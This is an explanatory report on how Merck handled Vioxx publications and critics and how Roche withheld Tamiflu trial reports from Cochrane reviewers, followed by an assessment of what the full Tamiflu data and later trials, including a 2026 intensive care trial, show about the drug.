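Merck's training course for sales staff divided journal articles into two kinds. Staff could show doctors "approved" articles, which gave reasons to prescribe Merck's products. "Background" articles were for the staff's own education, and mentioning one to a doctor broke company policy.

The VIGOR article became a sales tool for Merck. The New England Journal of Medicine sold about 929,000 reprints of it, most of them to Merck, and estimates of the journal's income from them range from $697,000 to $836,000. Wilkes's figures imply a little over half a million American doctors, so the journal sold nearly two copies for each. Every copy had the short passage on heart attacks without the three late cases. Berman accuses both the journal and the FDA of a conflict of interest. The sales gave the journal a financial reason not to correct the article, but they don't show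 that money influenced the editors' decision to accept it.

Merck also influenced who was credited with writing the articles. In 2008 Joseph Ross, Kevin Hill, David Egilman and Harlan Krumholz published a study in JAMA based on about 250 documents from the Vioxx lawsuits. They reported that Merck employees prepared manuscripts on clinical trials, sometimes with a medical publishing company, and then recruited academics, who often became the first or second author. They also reported that marketing staff planned review articles, hired companies to write them and found academics to sign them. One draft of the article on trial 078, the trial in people with mild memory problems, had "External author?" where the first author's name would go.

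The study reported how many Vioxx papers disclosed financial ties to Merck, although it is often cited as if it measured how many were ghostwritten. Of 24 articles on trials, 22 acknowledged Merck's funding, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. The documents establish that ghostwriting happened and was organised, but not how common it was.

Steven Ferris, the second author on the trial 078 article, called the claim that it was ghostwritten "simply false" and complained that Ross had relied on documents alone. Merck maintained that the outside authors had made real contributions. An academic can advise on a trial for years before anyone drafts the paper, so a late invitation to be an author doesn't prove that the academic did nothing. Ross and his three co-authors on the JAMA study had also been paid consultants to people suing Merck. None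 of this explains why half of the reviews disclosed no link to the company.

### ADVANTAGE

Hill and the same colleagues published an analysis of another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, in the Annals of Internal Medicine that year. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen for 12 weeks in about 5,500 people with osteoarthritis. Its stated purpose was to see which drug was easier on the stomach. The researchers concluded from Merck's internal documents that it was a seeding trial, one that a company runs mainly to get doctors used to prescribing a new drug. Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled the data, and some 600 doctors had enrolled patients. The patients, doctors and ethics committees did not know about the marketing purpose.

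The evidence for a marketing purpose is strong, because it comes from the marketing division's own papers. But the trial was randomised, and its results still had value. The FDA's reviewers counted the trial among their reasons for concern in February 2001, because it showed a trend towards more heart attacks on Vioxx.

The article, published in 2003, reported five heart attacks on Vioxx and one on naproxen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It said that a 73-year-old woman taking Vioxx had died of an unknown cause. In April 2005 the New York Times reported on emails from 2000 in which a Merck scientist judged that she had probably died of a heart attack, and a more senior colleague pressed to have the cause listed as "unknown" to avoid raising concerns. Merck also gave the cause as unknown in its reports to the FDA.

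Doctors often cannot establish why someone died suddenly, so "unknown" may have been a defensible description. But the reason given in the email is not defensible, because a classification should depend on the medical evidence, not on how readers will react. Counting her would have made the totals six and one, a difference that could still be due to chance. The first author, Jeffrey Lisse, told the newspaper that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and had written the first draft of the article, so he was poorly placed to notice a disputed death.

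### Pressure on critics

Singh, the Stanford rheumatologist who lectured for Merck, had favoured drugs like Vioxx until he saw the VIGOR results. He then asked Merck for more detail, including the rates of high blood pressure and heart failure. He later told the Senate Finance Committee that, after several requests failed, he added a slide to his lectures in which a man hiding under a blanket represented the missing data.

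According to Singh, he was warned of serious consequences if he kept asking, and told that Louis Sherwood, a senior vice-president at Merck, could make life "very difficult" for him at Stanford and elsewhere. Sherwood telephoned several of Singh's superiors to complain. Singh later learned that other researchers had been treated similarly, which he called a persistent pattern of intimidation. James Fries, a professor at Stanford, protested to Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive.

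Singh gave the senators documents on both the calls and Fries's complaint, so his account doesn't rest on memory alone. The threats are still an allegation. A company may reasonably object to a lecture it is sponsoring, and Sherwood might have described the calls as that kind of objection. Even so, going to a critic's employers is a poor way to settle a question about data, particularly when the company could have answered it by releasing the figures.

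Singh said that Gilmartin and another executive, David Anstice, acted at once and that the threats stopped. He said that from then on Merck answered his requests promptly and that, as far as he knew, its scientists hid nothing from him. He thanked them in his testimony, but he still thought the FDA should have made all the data behind Vioxx public when it approved the drug.

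## Why did it take Cochrane more than three years to get the Tamiflu trial reports?

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu because they expected it to prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital during a pandemic. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most, and perhaps all, of the official claims about these benefits to one 2003 article. Roche had paid for all ten trials in the article, and only two had appeared in medical journals. Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the unpublished data in September 2009. Roche gave them parts of ten trial reports, then a series of reasons for withholding the rest. It did not offer the reports of all 74 of its trials until April 2013.

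### The Kaiser analysis

*Impact of oseltamivir treatment on influenza-related lower respiratory tract complications and hospitalizations* (Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) pooled placebo-controlled trials in 3,564 people aged 13 to 97 with a flu-like illness. It counted hospital admissions for any reason and lower-airway infections, mainly bronchitis and pneumonia, that led to antibiotic treatment. Kaiser's co-authors were four Roche employees and a paid Roche consultant.

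| Patients and outcome | Tamiflu | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flu: complication treated with antibiotics | 4.6% | 10.3% |
| High-risk patients: complication treated with antibiotics | 45 of 368 (12.2%) | 74 of 401 (18.5%) |
| Confirmed flu: hospital admission | 9 of 1,350 (0.7%) | 18 of 1,063 (1.7%) |
| No confirmed flu: complication | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| No confirmed flu: hospital admission | 1.9% | 1.7% |

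Among people with confirmed flu, complications fell by 55% and hospital admissions by 59%. The admissions figure depends on only 27 admissions, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.18 to 0.87, so the true benefit could have been large or slight. There was no clear benefit for people who turned out not to have flu, as expected for a drug that acts on the flu virus. But they made up about a third of the patients, and a doctor who prescribes based on symptoms will treat them too.

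The complications recorded in the trials were also based on doctors' diagnoses. Roche told the BMJ's investigations editor, Deborah Cohen (2012), in *Roche responds* that its trials did not collect the chest X-rays the FDA wanted as proof of pneumonia. The American label never included the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications.

### A comment from Japan

After the H1N1 flu outbreak of April 2009, Britain's National Institute for Health Research commissioned Cochrane to update its review of Tamiflu and similar drugs. Tom Jefferson, who led the work, told colleagues to expect safety data but nothing new on effectiveness, as Doshi recalls in *Neuraminidase inhibitors* (2009). Two days later a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, submitted a comment on the existing review.

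Cochrane had reported that Tamiflu cut the odds of a lower respiratory complication by about two thirds. Hayashi pointed out that this conclusion came from the Kaiser article, not from Cochrane's own analysis of the trials. According to Cohen (2009), in *Complications*, Hayashi traced seven of the eight trials missing from the journals to conferences and meetings, and one to "data on file" at Roche. He calculated an odds ratio in Tamiflu's favour of 4.37 for these eight trials, compared with 1.81 for the two published trials, which chance could explain.

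The unpublished Tamiflu trials were the impressive ones, although researchers usually worry that disappointing trials go unpublished. Peter Gøtzsche, who led the Nordic Cochrane Centre, later asked why Roche had not published them if they really showed such effects (FiercePharma, *Roche responds to BMJ's letter, but fails to address question*, 2012). Hayashi had also caught a mistake by Cochrane's reviewers, who had relied on trials whose reports they had never seen. Doshi admitted that the update had begun "on a naive note".

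### "Within the coming days"

The reviewers first approached two of the Kaiser article's authors, who sent them to Roche. One of them, Hayden, told CIDRAP News that he could not find the raw data after several moves (*Reports probe Tamiflu benefits, call for clinical data transparency*). He stood by the findings but supported giving the reviewers access.

Jefferson wrote to Roche in September and needed the data by October (Payne 2012, *Tamiflu*). Roche asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have made all the data secret and barred the reviewers from disclosing even "the existence and terms of this Agreement". The reviewers declined because they had to be able to show readers where their numbers came from.

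On 8 October Roche gave a different reason, saying that an independent group with access to the reports was starting a similar meta-analysis and that Jefferson's request might conflict with it. Jefferson replied that he didn't understand why this should "lead to exclusivity". Roche's case was weak, because two groups can analyse the same trials, and any disagreement between them would be informative.

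The updated review, which the BMJ published in December, left out the eight trials and found too little evidence that Tamiflu prevents complications. James Smith (2009), Roche's medical leader for the drug, answered in the same issue in *Roche replies to the authors of the Cochrane Review on oseltamivir*. He wrote that companies did not routinely publish trial reports when Roche ran these studies, that European, American and Japanese regulators had accepted the reports, and that the American and Japanese regulators had inspected Roche between 1999 and 2000. Roche had put summaries of the ten trials online, and it told the BMJ that the full reports would follow on a password-protected site "within the coming days".

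Smith also questioned Jefferson's motives. Roche had turned down Jefferson's direct request for the data two months earlier, yet Smith asked why Jefferson, a paid consultant to Roche on flu between 1997 and 1999, had gone through a television company instead of approaching Roche. (Channel 4 News had investigated the drug with the BMJ.) In 2010 Roche made the narrower complaint that the first requests had come from journalists.

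### The first 3,200 pages

Roche gave the reviewers only the first section, or module, of each of the ten reports, about 3,200 pages in all. A full report usually had four or five modules. Roche later said a typical report on a large trial ran to 2,000 to 3,000 pages. At that length, the ten full reports would total 20,000 to 30,000 pages, and the reviewers had roughly a tenth to a sixth of the material.

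In June 2010 Roche said that the Cochrane reviewers had seemed satisfied in March. Doshi and colleagues concede that they had not immediately realised that anything was missing, which may explain some of the early delay. The missing parts included the full protocols and their amendments, without which nobody could check whether Roche had changed an outcome or a definition during a trial.

The reviewers also expanded their request. They had decided to base their next update on clinical study reports instead of journal articles. Their list of known trials grew from 26 to 123, most of them sponsored by Roche, and they asked for the reports on all the completed Roche trials. In July 2010 Roche promised to consider the request in light of its duties to patients and doctors, the law and the work involved.

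On 20 August Roche sent a much longer answer. It said it had already given outsiders more than companies generally provide without a confidentiality agreement, and as much as patient confidentiality and its intellectual property allowed. It doubted that some of the reviewers were independent or rigorous enough, and objected that they copied journalists into their emails. It added that many of the other trials studied how healthy volunteers' bodies process the drug and would be of little use in a meta-analysis.

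Roche also asked for a full analysis plan. The reviewers thought this reasonable and sent their published protocol in December. Roche wrote in April 2011 that "you have all the detail you need to undertake a review" and that weighing a drug's benefits and risks was the regulators' job.

By then the reviewers could also request reports from the European Medicines Agency, which had begun releasing them. In 2011, after a freedom-of-information request, the agency sent them what it had on 16 Tamiflu trials. These reports were also incomplete, because the agency had never asked Roche for the missing parts.

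### What the articles had left out

Even the partial reports changed the reviewers' view of the published evidence. Doshi and colleagues list things they could not have learned from journals, including how many trials existed, what the placebo contained, and that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose articles reported none. In January 2012 Cohen printed Roche's answers to questions about specific discrepancies.

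One concerned a trial that Treanor and colleagues published in 2000. Their article reported no serious adverse events related to the drug. Roche's report on the same trial listed ten serious events in nine patients, some of them on placebo, and classed three as possibly related to Tamiflu. Roche explained that one of the three was a pregnancy, which it recorded as routine. The other two, abdominal pain and a bowel infection, happened to one patient. That patient's doctor thought an antibiotic had definitely caused the infection but Tamiflu might have contributed.

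Roche's explanation is convincing about the drug, since neither patient is good evidence that Tamiflu causes harm, but it doesn't justify the article's wording. The doctor had not ruled out Tamiflu as the cause, and readers of the article could not tell that anyone had considered it.

Another discrepancy concerned the placebo. Roche had added dehydrocholic acid, which can cause nausea and diarrhoea, to match Tamiflu's bitter taste. If the placebo caused these symptoms, the trials would understate how often Tamiflu causes them. Roche replied that each 75 mg placebo capsule contained 6.7 mg of the acid. At the usual treatment dose of two capsules a day, that is less than 2% of the lowest daily dose prescribed as medicine. The acid therefore seems unlikely to have affected the results, but the question was fair, and the reviewers needed regulatory documents to raise it.

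In two trials of Tamiflu for preventing flu, Japanese regulatory papers recorded 314 nervous system and 24 psychiatric adverse events on Tamiflu, compared with 270 and 13 on placebo. The published articles mentioned only headaches. These counts don't prove harm, because they depend on the size of each group, and chance could explain both differences even if the groups were equal. Roche argued that a journal article is much shorter than a trial report and that the official prescribing information covered these effects, but the totals would have fitted into one sentence.

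The reviewers had a deeper worry about who counted as having flu. The trials randomised people with symptoms, tested them and based the main analysis on those with confirmed infection. In several trials the confirmed group was noticeably smaller on Tamiflu than on placebo, although equal numbers had entered. If Tamiflu weakened the antibody response that some tests measured, the analysis would leave out some treated patients who had flu, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Roche answered that it had fixed this method in the protocols with the regulators' agreement, that antibody levels rose similarly in both groups, and that the benefit remained statistically significant when it counted everyone randomised. Choosing a method in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it can't correct a test that the drug affects. Someone outside Roche needed the complete protocols and results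 to settle whether Tamiflu had affected the tests.

### Who wrote the articles?

Merck had hired companies to draft articles about Vioxx for academics to sign. In 2009 the BMJ and Channel 4 News reported that papers on Roche's Tamiflu trials had been ghostwritten too. Gøtzsche made the strongest form of this charge in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* (2011), writing that medical writers worked directly with Roche's marketing department and were told what conclusion to reach. He noted that at least one of the named authors denied it.

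In its 2012 answers to the BMJ, Roche neither admitted nor denied ghostwriting outright. The company said that between 1999 and 2002 medical writers commonly provided "writing support", and that the authors had full access to the data and the final say over the text. It said it had acknowledged such writers since new industry guidelines came out in 2003. A professional writer whom the article doesn't name is a ghostwriter in the ordinary sense, so Roche conceded the practice in substance, though not that marketing staff dictated the conclusions.

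### The BMJ campaign

By October 2012 Roche had still not delivered the ten reports. The BMJ put the correspondence on a public website. Its editor, Fiona Godlee, appealed to John Bell, an Oxford professor on Roche's board, in *Open letter to Roche about oseltamivir trial data* (2012), arguing that the directors were responsible for the company's behaviour "as individuals and collectively". She asked for the full reports and electronic data on individual patients, and wrote that 60% of the patient data from Roche's completed large treatment trials remained unpublished. The BMJ also announced that from January 2013 it would publish drug trials only if the sponsor agreed to share anonymised patient data on reasonable request.

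Roche replied that almost 80% of its Tamiflu data was already public, according to CIDRAP News' *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data* (2012). This figure and Godlee's can both be right, because Godlee looked only for published results from large treatment trials, while Roche considered all its clinical data and counted "Core Reports" on its website as public. The reviewers already had core reports and were asking for the remaining modules.

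Roche also said it had refused the later request because the reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement. They replied that Roche had offered them one only in 2009, not at the time of the later request.

As a compromise, Roche proposed in November that an advisory board of experts from universities and private institutions, including Cochrane, review all the Tamiflu data and agree on which analyses to do (CHEManager, *Roche Offers Compromise in Flu Drug Row*). The reviewers refused because their methods had been public for nearly two years and Roche had raised no specific objection to them (Medical Xpress, *Release all Tamiflu data as promised, argue researchers*, 2012).

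Roche held the data, and a board might have been useful only if both sides had held it and could not agree on how to analyse it. Roche was also paying for the board. A scientific group with an unrestricted grant from Roche would organise it, and three of its four leading advisers had recent financial ties to the company. One of them, Professor Osterhaus, told the reviewers that their concerns were "misplaced" and urged them to stop spending energy on a "pointless discussion about scientific integrity", according to Applied Clinical Trials (2013).

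On 2 April 2013, after refusing for years, Roche offered the reviewers the reports on "all 74 Roche sponsored trials" in an email from Don MacLean, who managed Tamiflu at the company (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). Roche would release them over the following months, after editing them to protect patients' privacy and its legitimate commercial interests. The reviewers welcomed the offer but were cautious, because Roche had already broken one promise and heavy editing could make the reports useless. GlaxoSmithKline had recently decided to release 30 reports on its rival flu drug, Relenza, which probably made Roche's refusal harder to defend.

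### Which of Roche's reasons held up?

Patient privacy was a real concern, since trial reports include details of individual patients' illnesses. But Roche dealt with it in 2013 by editing the reports, and it could have started on the ten it had promised in 2009. Editing tens of thousands of pages might justify a delay of months. Privacy also doesn't explain why Roche withheld the protocols, which set out the plan for a trial and contain no patient details.

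Commercial confidentiality is harder to judge, because Roche gave the reviewers no details of what it needed to protect. The ten trials dated from the late 1990s and the drug had been on sale for a decade, so a competitor had little obvious use for the results. In 2013, Roche kept the right to remove commercial material and was still able to release the reports.

Roche had given outsiders much of this material before. Two Harvard researchers, Miguel Hernán and Marc Lipsitch, signed an agreement and received electronic data sets from the ten Kaiser trials, followed by protocols and study reports. In 2011 they reported that Tamiflu reduced lower respiratory complications by 37% in people with confirmed flu. This is Roche's best evidence that it was willing to have its data checked. The reviewers also share some responsibility for the impasse. In *The Tamiflu story*, Jefferson (2012) refused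 to accept data with any conditions attached, "such as exclusivity or bans on sharing", though an agreement that only barred researchers from identifying patients would have been reasonable. The agreement Roche offered in 2009 was unreasonable because readers would have had to trust a Cochrane review whose data they couldn't see, just as they had trusted Kaiser's.

At least one important regulator lacked some of the trial data, despite the argument that regulators already had everything. Roche said it had made its full data "available" to health authorities, but the European Medicines Agency told the Cochrane reviewers that it lacked complete reports on at least 15 trials.

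Roche was partly right that many of the other trials would add little to a meta-analysis. When the new review came out in April 2014, Roche complained that the reviewers had asked for patient-level data on 77 trials and then used only summary tables from 20 reports, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Tamiflu spat* (2014). The reviewers called Roche's account of the patient data "disingenuous". Even if most of the reports were irrelevant, the reviewers had to see them, or at least their protocols, to know which to leave out.

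The expert panel turned out not to be needed for the data's release. By June 2013 the panel and the reviewers were planning separate analyses, but in *Re: New expert group agrees plan to analyse full data on oseltamivir* (2013) the reviewers doubted that both groups would get the same information.

Roche never withdrew its doubts about the reviewers. In 2014 it dismissed them as no authority on flu drugs and noted that they had described themselves as inexperienced with the large amounts of information in trial reports. They had indeed taken months to notice that most of the content of the ten reports was missing. But hardly anyone outside the drug companies and regulators had more experience. In 2012 Doshi and colleagues knew of only three other independent groups that had based a review mainly on such documents.

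## What did the full Tamiflu reports show, and has that finding held?

By April 2014 the Cochrane reviewers had 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and its rival Relenza. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used these reports and concluded that Tamiflu shortened flu by less than a day, made some patients vomit and had no clear effect on hospital admissions. Roche rejected the conclusions. A year later, researchers funded by Roche analysed individual patient data from nine trials and found that the drug cut admissions by more than half. Neither analysis covered people already seriously ill in hospital, and in 2026 a trial in intensive care found more deaths among patients assigned to Tamiflu.

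### Replacing the articles

Jefferson and colleagues took their numbers from the study reports and regulators' comments. They worked from more than 160,000 pages, and searched journals only to check for missed trials that the manufacturers had not run. They considered 53 trials and judged 46 sound enough to analyse, 20 of Tamiflu with 9,623 participants and 26 of Relenza. The full set of reports went online on 9 April 2014, according to a timeline from Oxford University's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), so anyone could check the review.

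The reports also exposed weaknesses in the trials. Half of the Tamiflu trials gave too little detail about how patients were randomly assigned. In 11 of the Tamiflu trials, the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so some patients or doctors may have guessed who was taking the drug.

| Outcome | Tamiflu compared with placebo (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Time to first relief of symptoms, adults | 16.8 hours shorter (8.4 to 25.1) |
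| Time to first relief of symptoms, otherwise healthy children | 29 hours shorter (12 to 47) |
| Hospital admission, adults | 0.15 percentage points apart (from nearly 1 point fewer to nearly 1 point more) |
| Pneumonia without confirmation, adults | 1.00 point lower (0.22 to 1.49) |
| Nausea, adults | 3.66 points higher (0.90 to 7.39) |
| Vomiting, adults | 4.56 points higher (2.39 to 7.58) |
| Psychiatric events, prevention trials | 1.06 points higher (0.07 to 2.76) |

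Adults who took Tamiflu felt better after 6.3 days instead of seven. About one patient in 22 vomited because of the drug. The reviewers detected no benefit in children with asthma.

Tamiflu did better at preventing flu. Among people who took it before they fell ill, the share who developed flu with symptoms fell by about three percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 3.88), and by more in households where someone already had flu. The reviewers did not accept this as evidence that the drug stops people from spreading the virus, an effect that would matter more in a pandemic.

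The psychiatric result comes from trials in which healthy people took Tamiflu for prevention, often for weeks. The treatment trials showed no clear overall increase in psychiatric events, although in the two main treatment trials these events were more common at the higher dose (p = 0.038). With so many outcomes examined, that dose effect could be due to chance. The reviewers also found that cardiac events were 0.68 percentage points less common in adults taking Tamiflu (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.00). Accepting the psychiatric figure as proof of harm would mean accepting the cardiac figure as proof of benefit, and neither is convincing.

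### What counts as pneumonia?

The pneumonia figure was the review's best support for stockpiling. If it is right, treating 100 adults would prevent one case. But none of the trials defined pneumonia, and investigators recorded it based partly on patients' own reports, without the chest X-rays that the FDA had wanted.

This could produce a false benefit. Suppose ten in every 1,000 patients in each group really have pneumonia, and doctors also mistake some lingering coughs for it. If Tamiflu makes people feel better sooner, fewer of them will complain of a cough, so doctors might record ten false cases per 1,000 on the drug and 20 on placebo. The totals would be 20 and 30, a difference of one percentage point, even though the drug had prevented no pneumonia.

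That is only a possibility, because careless diagnosis in a well-blinded trial usually adds similar numbers of false cases to both groups, which makes a real benefit harder to see. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the benefit was not significant. This fits the reviewers' suspicion, but those trials had fewer cases than the whole set, so even a real benefit could have failed to reach significance.

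### Everyone treated, or everyone with flu?

Roche had several complaints about the review, including that it ignored observational studies. The more serious reply came in 2015, when Dobson, Whitley and colleagues published *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* in the Lancet. They had individual patient data on 4,328 adults, whereas the Cochrane team had worked from summary tables. The scientific group behind the expert panel that Roche had proposed in 2012 funded the study. The group's money came from an unrestricted Roche grant, which had no conditions on how it was used.

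Dobson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 25.2 hours (16.0 to 36.2) among patients with confirmed flu. Chest complications that led to antibiotics fell from 8.7% to 4.9%, a relative risk of 0.56 (0.42 to 0.75). Hospital admissions fell from 1.7% to 0.6%, a relative risk of 0.37 (0.17 to 0.81).

When they counted all patients, with or without flu, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by only 17.8 hours, almost the same as Cochrane's 16.8. The two groups also found similar increases in nausea (3.7 and 3.66 percentage points) and vomiting (4.7 and 4.56). So by 2015 they largely agreed on what the trials had recorded but still disagreed about which patients to count.

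A hypothetical trial shows why that choice matters. In it, 1,000 people with flu-like symptoms receive a drug and another 1,000 receive a placebo. In each group, 600 people have flu and 400 have another infection. Without treatment, 10% of those with flu and 5% of the others develop a chest complication. The drug halves the risk for people with flu and does not change it for the others.

| Patients counted | Complications, drug | Complications, placebo | Relative risk |
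|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flu only | 30 of 600 (5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Everyone randomised | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 0.63 |

Counting only confirmed cases shows what the drug does to flu, which is what a doctor needs to know when a patient has tested positive. A health ministry deciding how much to buy needs the result for everyone in the trials, because in a pandemic without a quick test, doctors might have to give the drug to all patients with these symptoms. Including patients without flu makes a real effect look smaller and harder to tell from chance, because they add complications that no flu drug could prevent.

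Jefferson and colleagues also found some support for their earlier worry about the antibody tests. Patients on Tamiflu were less likely to have a rise in antibodies large enough to diagnose flu, with a relative risk of 0.92 (0.86 to 0.97), or about 50 fewer patients per thousand. If those 50 had flu that the tests missed, and they were sicker than average, excluding them from the analysis would make the drug look better than it was.

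The antibody tests probably explain only a little of the difference, though the reviewers were right to worry about them. If the invented drug were useless, 60 of the 600 flu patients in each group would have complications. To produce Dobson's relative risk of 0.56, about 29 of the 50 missed patients would need to have had complications, which is hard to believe when only one in ten flu patients overall did.

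According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016), the Cochrane group attributed the relief of symptoms to a general effect, while the researchers sponsored by Roche attributed it to an effect on the virus. Roche's side has the better argument on this point, because leaving out the people without flu raised the benefit from about 18 hours to 25, which would not have happened if Tamiflu relieved every feverish illness equally.

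The admissions result is less secure, because so few people in these trials went to hospital. Adding the patients without flu back into the 2003 Kaiser analysis shrinks its 59% fall in admissions to about 39%, and the confidence interval for the relative risk then runs from roughly 0.35 to 1.08. (This assumes that they were split between drug and placebo in the same proportion as the patients with flu.)

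Hanula and colleagues tested the claim that Tamiflu reduces hospital admissions in a larger analysis, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2023. They pooled 15 trials with 6,295 outpatients and counted only patients with confirmed flu, which favours the drug. The relative risk of admission was 0.77 (0.47 to 1.27). For patients at higher risk it was 0.65 (0.33 to 1.28), and for older patients the interval was too wide to be informative. Tamiflu might still prevent some admissions, but Dobson's estimate of 0.37 looks too favourable because it falls below the overall interval. Even if the true relative risk were 0.47, doctors would have to treat about 300 people to prevent one admission.

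### Patients already in hospital

Roche could point to a different kind of evidence that Tamiflu saved lives. In March 2014, a month before the Cochrane review, Muthuri and colleagues published an analysis of 29,234 patients from 78 studies who had been hospitalized with the 2009 pandemic strain. The odds of dying for patients given Tamiflu or a similar drug were 0.81 times those for patients given none (0.70 to 0.93), and 0.50 times if treatment started within two days of falling ill (0.37 to 0.67). Roche funded this study too, according to Fierce Pharma's *Roche's $1.5B Tamiflu pandemic FCA suit drags as federal judge allows case*.

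These patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. Doctors may give the drug to the sickest people first, which would make it look worse than it is. But patients also have to live long enough to receive it, which makes it look better. Suppose 1,000 people enter hospital and 20 die on the first day, before treatment. Doctors then give half of the remaining 980 a useless drug, and 40 people die in each half. The death rate is 8.2% in the treated group (40 of 490) and 11.8% in the untreated group (60 of 510), because the untreated group includes everyone who died on the first day. The odds ratio is 0.67, a bigger apparent benefit than the one Muthuri and colleagues reported. Adjusting for age or illness on admission doesn't remove this kind of error.

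A newer study of children has the same limitation. Milzer (2026) reports in *Largest Real-World Study Finds Early Flu Antiviral Treatment Reduces ICU Admissions* that hospitalized children who received Tamiflu were 31% less likely to be admitted to intensive care.

After the Cochrane review, The BMJ (2014) reported a call for the World Health Organization to reconsider its guidance and Tamiflu's place on its list of essential medicines. In 2017 the WHO moved the drug from the core list to the complementary list and limited the listing to critically ill hospital patients, the group for whom trial evidence was thinnest.

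A 2024 review of antivirals in severe flu, by Gao and colleagues, showed how thin the evidence on deaths was. It had only one trial, with 74 participants, that compared deaths on Tamiflu with deaths on placebo or ordinary care. The relative risk was 0.53, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.24, according to Trust the Evidence's *An Open Letter Demanding Answers from the UK CMOS on Oseltamivir*, a letter by Cochrane reviewers of the drug. That result is compatible with Tamiflu preventing nine deaths in ten or quadrupling them.

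### The intensive care trial

REMAP-CAP, an international trial that tests several treatments for severe lung infections at once, provided the first substantial randomised comparison of Tamiflu with no antiviral in intensive care. The comparison included 442 people aged 12 or over with confirmed flu who needed help with their breathing or drugs to support their blood pressure. The investigators assigned 162 to five days of Tamiflu, 156 to ten days and 124 to no antiviral. They halted the Tamiflu groups for these patients when a scheduled analysis crossed a preset threshold for concluding that the drug was inferior to no antiviral.

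ContagionLive's *REMAP-CAP and the Tamiflu “Pre-Release”* (2026) reports from the preprint that 19.8% of the five-day group, 19.4% of the ten-day group and 13.7% of the untreated group had died after 90 days. The adjusted odds ratios were 2.13 (1.03 to 4.52) for five days and 2.17 (1.05 to 4.64) for ten. The ranges in parentheses are credible intervals, meaning that under the trial's statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies inside. Under the same model, the probability of harm was about 98%.

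About 62 of 318 patients on Tamiflu died, as did 17 of 124 patients not on it. The unadjusted relative risk is about 1.4, with a conventional 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.3. The larger figures depend on how the investigators adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals.

The SGEM (2026), a website and podcast for emergency doctors, examines those adjustments. Only 79 of the 139 sites were willing to leave patients untreated. As a result, many Tamiflu patients came from hospitals with no comparison group. More of the Tamiflu patients also needed ventilators or blood-pressure drugs at the start. This imbalance should have made the drug look worse than it was, so adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap in deaths. Instead, the gap grew from 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points, perhaps because the model also adjusted for differences between sites. When the investigators compared only patients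 from sites offering the same options, the effect was much smaller and very uncertain.

There are other reasons for caution. Everyone knew who was taking the drug, which could have affected other treatment, and 42% of patients had already taken one dose. A trial that stops when its results cross a threshold also tends to exaggerate the effect, because it is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the results. Josh Farkas, an intensive care doctor, criticised the trial's Bayesian methods, but Berry Consultants' *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results and Discussion* argues that the issues he raised do not depend on those methods. The raw figures support that, since a non-Bayesian analysis of 79 deaths is uncertain too.

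The SGEM lists weaknesses in the trial but still advises against routine Tamiflu for patients this ill. That advice seems right, because the trial makes a large benefit in intensive care unlikely, although it hasn't proved that the drug kills people.

The trial provides much less evidence about anyone else. Patients had been ill for a median of five days before they entered it, and the signs of harm were weaker in those who entered earlier in their illness. A drug that blocks the virus may help while the virus is multiplying but do nothing once the main problem is inflamed, failing lungs. In *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, Burrell, Webb and Cheng, who helped run the trial in Australia, tell people taking Tamiflu at home to continue, and say nobody yet knows how it could harm patients in intensive care.

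### What doctors are told now

The investigators saw the results in March 2026, as the Australian flu season approached. They alerted the health authorities, and Australian intensive care units received advice to pause the drug before the full results were public. The preprint, which had not yet passed peer review, followed on 27 July, according to UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*.

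British researchers, by contrast, continued to assign critically ill people to Tamiflu or no Tamiflu in RECOVERY, a large trial in hospital patients. Sandercock (2026), in *RECOVERY trial DMC report in response to presentation of REMAP CAP oseltamivir*, told the investigators that the monitoring committee had reviewed the new results alongside data from RECOVERY's own patients and saw "no cogent reason" to change the trial. *RECOVERY continues to include critically ill patients in influenza antiviral comparisons* (RECOVERY trial, 2026) calls a major, previously unknown harm possible but "very surprising". Continuing the trial is defensible, because 79 deaths have not settled the question and RECOVERY can add more evidence. Giving the drug routinely outside a trial is harder to defend, because nobody will learn from the outcome.

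Most official advice still favours treatment. *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2026), which covers the WHO's 2024 guideline, conditionally recommends Tamiflu for severe flu within 48 hours of the start of illness. For people with mild flu at high risk of getting worse, it recommends a newer drug, baloxavir. The evidence for the WHO's treatment advice was of low or very low certainty. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends Tamiflu as soon as possible for hospital patients, even if they have been ill for more than two days.

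The UK Health Security Agency goes further in its January 2026 *Guidance on use of antiviral agents for the treatment and prophylaxis*. The guidance makes Tamiflu the first choice for severe flu and for milder flu in people at risk, though it usually advises no antiviral for healthy people. Its key evidence includes Dobson's figure of a 60% fall in admissions and Muthuri and colleagues' finding of lower mortality. Both analyses received funding from Roche, and the mortality analysis was not a trial.

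A later version of the guidance mentions the REMAP-CAP deaths but keeps Tamiflu as first choice in critical illness. Trust the Evidence's *Leading you up the Garden Path* complains that the guidance omits the 2014 Cochrane review and doesn't explain why the deaths didn't change the advice. Its authors worked on the Cochrane review, so they have a stake in the dispute. But they have a good case for seeing the government advisers' assessment, because readers can't judge whether waiting for RECOVERY is reasonable without knowing how the advisers weighed the evidence.

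### Stockpiles and a lawsuit

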